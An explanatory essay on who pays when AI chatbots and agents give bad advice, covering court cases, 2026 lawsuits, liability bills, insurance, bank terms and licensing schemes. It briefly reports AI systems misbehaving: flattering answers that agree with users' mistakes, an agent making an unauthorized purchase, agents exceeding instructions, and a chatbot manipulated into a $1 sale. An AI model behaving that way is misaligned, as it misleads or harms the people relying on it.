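Product liability law helps a client only if a court accepts that the harm came from a product. A company that offers a chatbot can argue that it provides a service, or that the chatbot's answers are speech. The client of a service normally has to prove negligence, while the maker of a defective product can owe damages without having been careless. If the answers are speech, the US Constitution limits how far any law can penalize mistakes in them.

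### A mushroom guide and a horseradish poultice

Two Americans used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They sued G. P. Putnam's Sons, which had bought copies from a British publisher and had not written or edited the text. In Winter v. Putnam (1991), a federal appeals court in California ruled for Putnam. The court held that strict product liability covers physical objects, not the ideas in a book, and that extending it to ideas would discourage people from sharing them. The negligence claim also failed, because a publisher has no duty to check the facts in the books it publishes.

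The judges distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much as they use a compass. They also suggested that software might count as a product if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. On that reasoning, a planning assistant that miscalculates loan repayments resembles a faulty chart, while one that discusses the merits of expanding resembles the mushroom guide. But Putnam's defense to the negligence claim would work poorly for an AI developer, because Putnam distributed someone else's text, whereas a developer trains the model that writes the answer.

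The European Union's top court reached a similar result in 2021. The Austrian newspaper Krone had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours, when the columnist meant minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court ruled that the newspaper was not a defective product under the EU's 1985 rules, because the advice was a service and its error was unrelated to the physical newspaper. National law could still make a careless publisher or columnist pay.

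In both cases, every reader got the same text. In Lowe v. SEC (1985), the US Supreme Court let a man who had lost his registration as an investment adviser go on publishing newsletters because they did not tailor advice to individual clients. A chatbot that reads a shop's ledgers and answers the owner's questions is closer to a personal adviser than to a newsletter. That weakens the speech defence, but it also makes the chatbot's answer look more like a service than a product.

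### What courts have decided

The clearest ruling on a chatbot's bad advice came in a small claim against Air Canada, described in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Christopher Rivers, of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, called this argument "a remarkable submission".

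In February 2024 Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Another page of the airline's website stated the real policy, but Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one page over another. Although Moffatt had lost only money, he could recover it because he was dealing directly with the company whose advice he relied on, as in the line of cases that began with Hedley Byrne.

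Moffatt was decided by a small-claims tribunal, so other courts need not follow it. It was also an easy case, because the chatbot misstated its deployer's own policy, which any employee could have looked up. A forecast for a shop's expansion can't be checked against an existing document in the same way. California now also bars the argument that failed in Moffatt. Under a law in force since January 2026, defendants there cannot argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

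Garcia v. Character Technologies is the best-known American case on whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with characters on Character Technologies' app. She sued the company and Google, alleging among other things that the app was defectively designed. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expression in it.

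This ruling decided whether the case could continue, and a judge deciding that question assumes the alleged facts are true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided those facts and no higher court reviewed the reasoning.

Conway's distinction gives clients a reason to sue over how the developer built the model. A client misled by a flattering answer might argue that the developer trained the model on users' approval without testing whether the model then agreed with users' mistakes. Such a claim avoids the problem in Winter, but it requires evidence from inside the company. The claim also gives the developer more of a stake in its training methods, which it controls, than in any particular answer.

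Two defamation cases show how companies use warnings as a defence. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because its warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact. The journalist had not believed it. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over invented criminal accusations, and The Regulatory Review's *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability* describes a similar argument by Google. Neither Walters nor Starbuck was a client of the chatbots, and a client who relied on an answer despite seeing the warning may find it harder to hold the company liable.

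Regulators can also act against a company that oversells its advisor. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", and the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a settlement finalized in 2025, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and agreed not to make such claims without evidence. Penalties like this give companies a reason to test their advisors, or at least to stop advertising them as lawyers.

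### The 2026 suits over medical advice

Several people have sued OpenAI over health advice from ChatGPT. These claims are allegations, not findings.

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in July (The News International, *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims*, 2026). He alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). He also accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*).

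In October, David Rosenthal of Washington state brought a similar suit, described in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications, told him what doses to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He says he was hospitalized with mental health problems. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers the most serious case, in which the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

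These plaintiffs have an advantage over the shop owner because they allege physical or psychological harm, not just financial loss. They still have to prove that better advice would have changed what happened. Winters, for example, would have to show that he would have gone to hospital in time. The stored conversations may help prove this.

Showing that an AI advisor practised without a licence may do little to show that its advice was negligent. In Brown v. Shyne, a 1926 New York case, a patient said that an unlicensed chiropractor had paralysed her. The state's highest court held that the missing licence did not prove careless treatment. New York later changed that rule by statute for medicine, but the case shows why whether someone broke a licensing law and whether they made a harmful mistake are separate questions. A court could find that ChatGPT cannot lawfully practise medicine and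 still ask whether the particular advice was negligent.

*New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that eight states also sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults in violation of consumer protection laws.

### What the terms of service disclaim

Developers' standard terms leave most of the risk with the user. In its consumer terms in force at the start of 2025, OpenAI offered the service "as is", told users not to treat its output as a substitute for professional advice, and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A shop owner who had paid $20 a month for the past year could therefore recover at most $240 of a $40,000 loss. Anthropic's consumer terms had a similar cap.

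In October 2025 OpenAI also listed tailored legal or medical advice, without a licensed professional's involvement, among the forbidden uses of its services. ChatGPT continued to answer health questions, and in January 2026 OpenAI launched a health version, which it said was not meant for diagnosis or treatment. An injured user could argue that OpenAI encouraged people to rely on ChatGPT in ways that its terms forbid.

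Courts do not enforce every such term. In Tunkl v. Regents (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign before treating him. British law does not let a business exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The terms also don't bind someone who never accepted them, such as the shop owner whose accountant forwarded the forecast, but he would first have to show that the developer owed him a duty. Disclaimers are probably strongest against adults who have lost only money, which is the usual harm from bad financial and legal advice.

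### Proposals for new liability

Lawmakers disagree about who should pay and for what. The table compares the main American proposals with the EU directive that takes effect on 9 December 2026.

| Measure | Who would pay | For what harm | Standard | Would a disclaimer help? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S7263, original | Deployer | Losses from advice that requires a licence | Unclear whether fault is needed | No, not just by disclosing that it is a chatbot | Replaced in May |
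| New York S7263, amended | Deployer, to the state | No harm needed; penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Knowingly letting a chatbot pose as a professional | No, not just by disclosing that it is a chatbot | Stalled in a Senate committee |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot provider | Injury to a user | Strict liability | Probably not for physical injury | In an Assembly committee |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Mainly the developer | Physical, emotional or financial | Careless design or warnings, or an unreasonably dangerous defect | Bill restricts waivers | Not enacted |
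| RISE Act (US) | The professional; developer protected | Harm to the professional's client | Existing malpractice law | Developer would seldom need one | Not enacted |
| CLAIM Act (US) | Developer | Harm by AI agents, apparently to third parties | Still in draft | Third parties have not agreed to one | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Developer | Unintended actions against third parties | Still in draft | Third parties have not agreed to one | Discussion draft |
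| EU product liability directive | Manufacturer, including software developers | Death, injury, damage to private property or data | Defect, without proof of carelessness | No | Applies from 9 December |

**New York.** Senator Kristen Gonzalez, who also sponsored the accuracy-warning bill that the governor vetoed, introduced S7263 in April 2025. The State Assembly has a companion bill. The original text would have barred a chatbot from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it. It covered medicine, law, engineering and other professions, but not accountancy. An injured client could have sued for actual damages.

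The deployer would have paid, and a developer that only licensed its model to the deployer would have been exempt. OpenAI would have been liable for ChatGPT, which it runs itself, but not for a legal assistant that another firm built on its model. That firm would have borne the cost of bad advice without being able to retrain the model, unless it could get the developer to agree to compensate it.

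A New York State Bar Association committee supported the bill in *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026), but other lawyers pointed to the bill's loose wording. In *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, Yolin (2026) expected the bill's effect to depend on how courts interpreted terms like "substantive", and thought it might increase lawsuits more than it reduced unlicensed practice. The law firm Dechert noted that the range of professions the bill covers and the right it gives clients to sue could expose companies to more liability than comparable measures in other states.

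The bill's sponsor, Gonzalez (2026), wrote in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* that chatbots could still give general advice as long as they did not present themselves as licensed professionals, but the bill's original text made no such exception. An amendment of 26 May 2026 brought the bill closer to her description by forbidding only the knowing impersonation of a professional, so a chatbot could give terrible medical advice without breaking the rule if it did not pose as a doctor. The amendment also removed the client's right to sue, which Gonzalez had defended in March, and left enforcement to the state's attorney general.

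Neither version became law. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the bill went to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June without a full Senate vote. New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still listed it there in late November. The companion bill had reached a third reading in the State Assembly. Both will lapse at the end of 2026 unless the legislature acts first.

A less noticed New York bill comes closer to addressing the shop owner's problem. It would impose liability for wrong or misleading chatbot information that causes "financial loss or other demonstrable harm", according to BillTrack50's *NY S05668*. The bill has been in committee since January. The chatbot law New York enacted in October, as Levy reports, prohibits a dozen features of companion chatbots used by children and does not address the quality of professional advice.

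New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would make chatbots products by law, so courts would not have to decide whether they are, the question that divided Winter from the chart cases. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) explains that providers would have to ensure that their chatbots did not injure users, and would be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* reports that one committee approved the bill on 19 October and sent it to another. The bill was with that second committee in mid-November, according to Giella.

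The bill follows the *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model text by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and two other advocacy groups. An Illinois bill, the *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), uses much the same language. It returned to the House Rules Committee in March (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*).

If courts read "injury" as they usually do in product liability cases, strict liability would cover a user who took a fatal dose on a chatbot's advice but not one who took out a bad loan. It would still require proof that the chatbot caused the injury, which is difficult if the user was already ill or had several sources of advice.

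**Bills in Congress.** UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* discusses the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under federal law. A deployer could also be liable, for example if it substantially changed the system. The bill counts financial injury as harm, so it could cover the shop owner's loss. It would also restrict contract terms that waive liability.

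Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect an AI developer from civil suits when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the developer's tool to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, its known limits and the instructions it follows, and keep them up to date. The developer would lose this protection for recklessness or wilful misconduct. The client could still sue the professional.

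In De Chiara and colleagues' model, making the professional liable works well while AI tools are unreliable enough to need checking, or if buyers can see how reliable the tools are. The disclosures that the RISE Act would require could therefore make its protection easier to defend, but only if they include measured error rates for the professional's kind of work. An accountant could not judge from a general description of an AI tool's limits whether to check its forecasts for small retailers. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027, when this Congress ends.

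Two newer drafts came after AI agents broke into other companies' systems, and neither seems to offer much to clients. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act as making it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes it more broadly, as helping "those harmed" by AI systems. The narrower description fits a company whose network an agent has damaged, but a person who follows bad advice is the AI system's client, not a third party, and is harmed through their own decision.

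*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The announcement lists safety frameworks, incident reports and civil penalties, but no right for clients to claim damages. In December, the newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Like the CLAIM Act, the draft would not help a shop owner who took out a loan on a chatbot's advice.

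### The European rules

The European Commission's *Liability for defective products* notes that the EU updated its 1985 product liability rules in 2024. The new directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, software counts as a product whether it runs on a customer's device or over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. If an accounting-software firm builds a model into its assistant, the model counts as a component, and an injured person can claim from the model's developer as well as the firm. The directive does not cover free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

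A product is defective if it is not as safe as people are entitled to expect. For software that learns, a court can consider how it changes after sale. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by updates it controls, and it cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Suppose a dosing assistant recommends ten times the right amount of a drug, and a patient who takes it is injured. Once the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant records. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The developer can try to rebut these presumptions.

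However, the preamble states that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product. A developer would probably cite this and the Krone ruling to argue that a chatbot's answer is information. The patient would reply that the wrong answer came from defective software. The patient's case looks strongest if the tool was built to calculate doses, and weaker if it was a general chatbot asked about home remedies. European courts will have to decide when a wrong answer counts as a product defect.

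The directive would not help the shop owner under any reading. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data not used for work at all. The directive excludes pure economic loss, so a client who loses savings on a chatbot's investment advice would have to rely on national contract or negligence law.

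The Commission proposed a second directive in 2022 to make it easier to prove negligence involving AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In October 2026 Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, described the withdrawal as "a big mistake". Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, answered that the EU's AI Act already provides a full rulebook. According to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also considers the act sufficient for autonomous agents.

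The AI Act lets regulators demand information and fine companies, but it does not give an injured person a right to compensation. Kokalari's argument is therefore stronger on how to prevent harm than on who pays for it. But reviving the old proposal would do little for people who take bad advice, because its preamble excluded cases in which an AI system only gave advice and a human then made the harmful decision. The theory was that such cases were no harder to prove than others, which is doubtful when a client faces a developer that holds all the records.

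### The case for liability, and who might lose access to advice

Gonzalez argues that someone who poses as a doctor and makes a patient ill would face criminal charges, so a company whose chatbot does the same should also be liable. This is persuasive when a chatbot falsely claims to hold a licence, which even critics of the original bill wanted to prohibit. It is harder to decide whether a company should be liable for honest advice that turns out to be careless.

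The technology trade group NetChoice (2026) opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that AI systems are not products and that existing fraud and negligence laws are enough. Moffatt supports this view when a business misinforms its own customers. This argument is less convincing when someone asks a free chatbot about a lease, because that person may struggle to show that the developer owed any duty, and the terms of service may limit the claim to $100.

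A stronger objection is that liability could deprive poor people of the only advice they can afford. In Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), the law lecturer Oliver Roberts predicts that the original S7263 would have led companies to disable anything close to legal help. People who represent themselves in court would suffer most, while lawyers might gain business. Low-income Americans often have nobody to ask besides a chatbot. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in 2022 that they got no help, or not enough, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems.

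Suppose 1,000 tenants each want to recover a $1,000 deposit. Without help, 400 succeed. A chatbot raises that to 600, because it helps 250 who would have failed and misleads 50 who would have succeeded. The tenants are $200,000 better off in total. If the developer had to compensate the 50 misled tenants in full, it would owe $50,000, or $50 for each tenant it advised. A paid service could add that to its price, and the average tenant would still be better off. A free chatbot would have to start charging or stop answering, and some tenants could not afford the $50.

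The objection holds only if the chatbot helps. In the Oxford trial, people who used chatbots from 2024 for medical decisions did no better than those who used whatever they normally would. If that were also true of the tenants, they would lose little if the chatbot were withdrawn. People with no savings are also the least able to bear the loss when the advice is wrong, so anyone arguing from their interests has to count the 50 as well as the 250.

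Negligence law can accommodate both groups better than strict liability can. Suppose checking the chatbot's answers on filing deadlines against official rules would cost $10,000 and save 30 of the 50 misled tenants their deposits. A developer that skipped the check would owe those 30 tenants $30,000. A developer that made the check would owe nothing, provided no other reasonable precaution was available. It could then keep the service free if it could afford the $10,000.

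Legislators could also specify the precautions in advance. The Regulatory Review's article recommends the approach Congress took in 1970 to credit bureaus, which had defended their errors much as AI companies do now. Congress required "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and made the bureaus reinvestigate entries that people disputed. The bureaus adapted without the disruption critics had predicted. The comparison is imperfect because a bureau can delete a false entry from a file, while a model generates each answer anew and may repeat an error in different words. But a developer can add a reported error to its tests and check whether the next version still makes it. A court would not need to understand how the model works to find a developer careless if the developer had known for months that its chatbot gave tenants the wrong filing deadline.

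## Warranties, insurance and deposits

An advisor, or a company behind it, can commit money in advance by promising to pay for mistakes, buying insurance, or leaving a deposit that it loses if the advice is bad. By contrast, a lawsuit settles who pays only after the harm, and often only after an argument about whether someone was careless.

### What a promise to pay reveals

Suppose two companies sell answers to questions about leases. One company's model is wrong 2% of the time and the other's 10%, but clients cannot tell which is which. A promise to pay $1,000 for each wrong answer would cost the better company $20 per answer on average, and the other $100. If clients will pay $60 more for an answer that carries the promise, the better company gains $40 per answer by making it, while the other would lose $40. Clients can then tell the two apart by who makes the promise. This works at any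 extra price between $20 and $100, but above $100 both companies would make the promise.

The promise also gives the weaker company a reason to improve. Cutting its error rate to 2% would save it $80 per answer, or $80 million a year on a million answers. Retraining one model could lower the error rate for every client at once.

These arrangements work only if clients can verify errors. If clients notice only one error in ten, the promise costs the two companies $2 and $10 per answer. Both can then afford it at the extra price of $60, so the promise doesn't show which company gives better advice. One failed expansion doesn't prove that a forecast was bad, so a company could promise to refund its fees if fewer than 60% of the outcomes it gave a 70% chance occur. When AI agents spend money, evidence of their instructions may be missing. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed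 Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorized.

The promise must also be enforceable. A start-up with too few assets to pay a court judgment can offer $1,000 per error at little risk, because it will close if many clients claim. Many software companies' terms instead put the risk on customers. According to PromptArmor, Docker even requires customers to indemnify it for harm involving its AI features.

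Finally, a warranty must not let clients profit by provoking errors. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts how users manipulated a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a $70,000 car for $1. Under a simple warranty of $1,000 per error, someone who found one question that a model always gets wrong could ask it 10,000 times and claim $10 million. The company could pay only for documented losses from ordinary use, but each such condition gives it another reason to refuse honest claims. Even honest clients may bring mostly hard cases. If people pay to have only unusual leases checked, and the model is wrong about 15% of them, the warranty costs the company an average of $150 per answer.

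### How an insurer turns errors into a bill

A company that doesn't want to carry this risk can pay an insurer to take it. On 10,000 warranted answers a year, the insurer would expect to pay out $200,000 for the better company and $1 million for the other. It sets each premium by adding its own costs and profit to the expected payout. The weaker company then pays for its higher error rate every year, including years when few clients claim.

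Insurers face adverse selection too, because only the worse company would buy cover at the average price of $600,000. An insurer therefore needs to test the model before setting a price. It can also require the company to keep records, have a professional review high-stakes answers, and report any change of model.

Neely (2026), in *AIUC $40m*, argues that "the premium becomes the audit", and that companies won't be able to deploy an agent nobody will insure. This is plausible where customers or the law require insurance, as the law does for drivers. But a developer whose terms cap its liability at $100 has much less reason to buy insurance.

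Full insurance cover can remove the incentive that liability creates. Under strict liability, the accountant in the earlier example had good reason to spend $800 on checking a forecast. With full cover at a fixed premium, checking would save him nothing. A deductible, the part of each loss that the insured person still pays, restores the incentive only if it is at least $26,700, the same amount he would have to own for checking to be worth its cost without insurance. Few accountants would want such a policy. The insurer could instead refuse to pay unless the accountant checked. This is practical if the software logs when he opened the ledgers, though a log can't prove that he read them carefully.

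### When one fault reaches every client

Insurance is cheap when losses are independent, because the number of claims is then predictable. Losses can stop being independent when clients rely on copies of one model, since the copies can all make the same mistake. The table compares three ways in which 10,000 clients could each face a 2% yearly chance of losing $1,000. It assumes that the insurer keeps enough capital to pay all claims in all but the worst 1% of years, and that this capital costs it 10% a year.

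| Source of the errors | Average yearly loss | Loss the insurer must be able to pay | Premium per client, before other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each client's error is independent | $200,000 | $233,000 | $20 |
| Ten models with 1,000 clients each; a fault strikes all of a model's clients | $200,000 | $2 million | $38 |
| One model; a fault strikes everyone | $200,000 | $10 million | $118 |

The average loss is the same in each case, but the last premium is almost six times the first. Spreading clients over ten models helps a lot here because the example assumes their faults are independent. Real models share many errors, so the saving would be smaller.

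Shared faults also make past claims a poor guide to the risk. In the one-model case, there is an 82% chance of ten years in a row without a claim. An insurer who took that record as proof of safety would charge far too little, so insurers have to base premiums on tests of the model rather than on claims statistics, as car insurers do.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a developer's mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. In October, the newspaper had reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A single fault that cost a million users $1,000 each would cause $1 billion in damage.

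### What insurers sell and what they exclude

The German reinsurer Munich Re has backed performance guarantees for AI since 2018. The seller of an AI system promises its customer a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers the seller's payments to the customer if the system falls short. These guarantees work better for tasks with a measurable error rate, such as detecting fraud, than for open-ended advice.

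Armilla, a start-up that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. Its chief executive gave the example of a chatbot that was right 95% of the time when Armilla first tested it but later only 85% of the time, in which case the policy could pay for resulting claims. A chatbot that had been right 85% of the time from the start would still meet its baseline, so this kind of cover protects against deterioration more than against mediocre advice.

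AIUC, the company Neely discusses, combines a security and reliability standard for AI agents with insurance. It has raised $40 million and advertised cover of up to $50 million. *The risk-averse skydiver building insurance for AI agents* (Sellers, 2026) profiles Harbor, a newer entrant. An auditor that pays claims with its own money has a reason to be strict that the Gujarat factories' auditors lacked. But a start-up has a weaker reason if it arranges policies for a commission while another insurer carries the risk. These companies publish coverage limits more readily than premiums or claims, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the policies work.

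The closest equivalent to a doctor's malpractice insurance for an AI system is in Utah. In January 2026 the state began letting a system made by the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 routine medicines without a doctor's decision, for $4 each. Politico reported that Doctronic had obtained a malpractice policy covering the system, which would hold the system to the same level of responsibility as a doctor. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. Even if they found no mistakes, the true error rate in a class could still be about 1.2%. If a harmful mistake costs $100,000 on average, one such mistake in every 25,000 renewals would use up the whole $4 fee. Reviewing 250 renewals can therefore reveal a badly faulty system, but it is too few for an insurer to set a premium. Excluding riskier medicines, as Utah did with painkillers, probably does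 more to make the system insurable.

Ordinary business policies are starting to exclude AI. Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, warns that insurers never designed conventional policies for AI agents, and that disputes over cover may already be forming. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, while professional liability insurance usually covers financial loss from bad advice. An exclusion drafted by the insurer W. R. Berkley therefore matters more to the shop owner, because it extends to professional policies and applies to almost any use of AI. If the accountant's policy contained it, the owner could win in court but collect only what the accountant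 could pay from their own assets.

### Bank terms that leave the loss with the customer

Some companies use contracts to avoid having a stake in the outcome. *Banks warn customers* (Mark, November 2026) listed six American banks that had limited their responsibility for customers' AI agents: Citi, PNC, Citizens, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) and *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) are similar reports.

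JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026), last updated on 18 March, confirms the reports about the bank, and its wording predates them. Under the agreement, the bank treats an agent's instructions as if the customer had given them "personally" and has no obligation to check whether they were valid. The customer is responsible if the agent misinterprets an instruction, does something unintended or "exceeds the authority you gave it". Customers who withdraw their consent must be able to prove that they did so in time. The bank's *Terms of use* for its website repeat the rule on errors and require agents to identify themselves as AI.

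Haykel describes how, in February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite safeguards meant to prevent this. If an agent made such a payment from a JPMorgan account, the customer would bear the loss under the contract. That should seldom happen for now. In October, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them (Hong, 2026, *You don’t want rogue agents*).

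A contract cannot remove every legal protection. According to Backbase, US Regulation E caps a consumer's loss from an unauthorized electronic transfer at $50 if the consumer reports it within two days. But a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave account access to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorized. Banks will presumably argue that an agent counts as such a person. That argument looks stronger when the agent misunderstands its owner than when a thief hijacks it, yet Mark reports that Citi may treat even a thief's transfers as authorized if the agent exposed the login details. Nobody has settled whether such terms can override the regulation, and lawyers expect litigation, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. The regulation covers only consumer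 accounts, so it would not protect the shop's business account.

The banks have a fair point, since they neither chose nor trained the agent. Customers who bear the loss have a reason to supervise the agent and limit its access. But they can't retrain it, and the developer, which could, may have capped its own liability. Tearsheet's *How American Express is fixing the weak link in agentic commerce* describes a different approach, in which American Express extends purchase protection to transactions by AI agents and verifies what the user intended. A record of that intention lets the card company tell an agent's mistake from a customer's regret, which the banks struggle to do without one.

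### Deposits that an operator can lose

A deposit makes a promise easier to enforce because someone else already holds the money. Suppose the operator of an AI agent could gain $500 from one dishonest recommendation, and clients can prove one in ten such recommendations. The deposit deters this dishonesty only if the operator would lose at least $5,000 when caught. Setting that sum aside costs an honest operator about $500 a year if capital costs 10% a year.

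Deposits also discourage operators from abandoning a disgraced agent and starting again under a new identity, because they get no money back and have to pay another $5,000. But a deposit large enough to deter one dishonest recommendation may be far too small to compensate everyone harmed. If the same fault harms 1,000 clients, a $5,000 deposit gives them $5 each.

The Ethereum blockchain already runs on deposits of this kind. People who help confirm transactions lose part of their deposit if they sign two conflicting records, which software can prove from the signatures. No such proof exists for bad advice about a lease, so somebody has to judge it. If the client receives the forfeited money, a false complaint may be worth trying. Requiring clients to risk a small deposit of their own makes this less tempting. A false claim for $1,000 with a 5% chance of success is worth $50 on average, but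 a client who forfeits a $100 deposit if the claim fails loses $95 of it on average. An honest client with a 60% chance would still go ahead. However, someone with no savings might not be able to afford the deposit.

### Making developers pay to be tested

A regulator could require a similar stake from developers before they sell advice. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) analyse a rule under which a developer pays an entry fee and can earn it back only through a licence whose value depends on test results. In their model, the licence caps the price the developer may charge. They also mention a version in which the developer starts with a credit and pays penalties according to the evidence, which is close to a deposit.

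Suppose a regulator wants to keep out models that are wrong at least 5% of the time. It charges $1 million for a test of 100 random questions. A developer receives a licence worth $8 million if its model gets at most two wrong, and nothing otherwise.

| True error rate | Chance of passing | Average gain after paying the fee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | −$984,000 |
| 5% | 12% | −$54,000 |
| 4% | 23% | $857,000 |
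| 2% | 68% | $4.4 million |

The regulator never learns any model's true error rate, but developers who know their model's rate will mostly make the right choice about whether to take the test. The fee also stops them from retaking the test until they get lucky. If attempts were free, a developer whose model had a 5% error rate would have a 72% chance of passing at least once in ten tries. With the fee, that developer would lose money on average with each attempt.

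Singh and colleagues assume that developers act rationally on what they expect to earn. But an overconfident developer might enter a bad model, and a small developer with a good model might be unable to raise $1 million for a test it has a one-in-three chance of failing. The licence would also have to lapse when the model changes, because otherwise a developer could pass the test with one version and sell another.

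Their main theorem identifies which requirements such a scheme can enforce without letting in bad models or keeping out good ones. Apart from a technical condition, a requirement is enforceable if every random mixture of models that fail it also fails. Checklists often break this rule. Suppose a chatbot must be wrong less than 5% of the time in English and less than 5% in Spanish. One model is wrong 8% of the time in English and 1% in Spanish, and another has the reverse error rates. Both fail, but a developer can pass by sending each question to one of them with equal probability, because the combined chatbot is wrong 4.5% of the time in each language.

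If the licence's value is a sum of amounts for individual answers, the mixture earns the average of what the two models would earn, so if entry is worthwhile for the mixture, it is also worthwhile for at least one of the failing models. To be sure of keeping out every failing model, the regulator would have to require the two error rates to add up to less than 5%, which would exclude a model that is wrong 4% of the time in each language. Selling separate licences for English and Spanish would avoid this problem.
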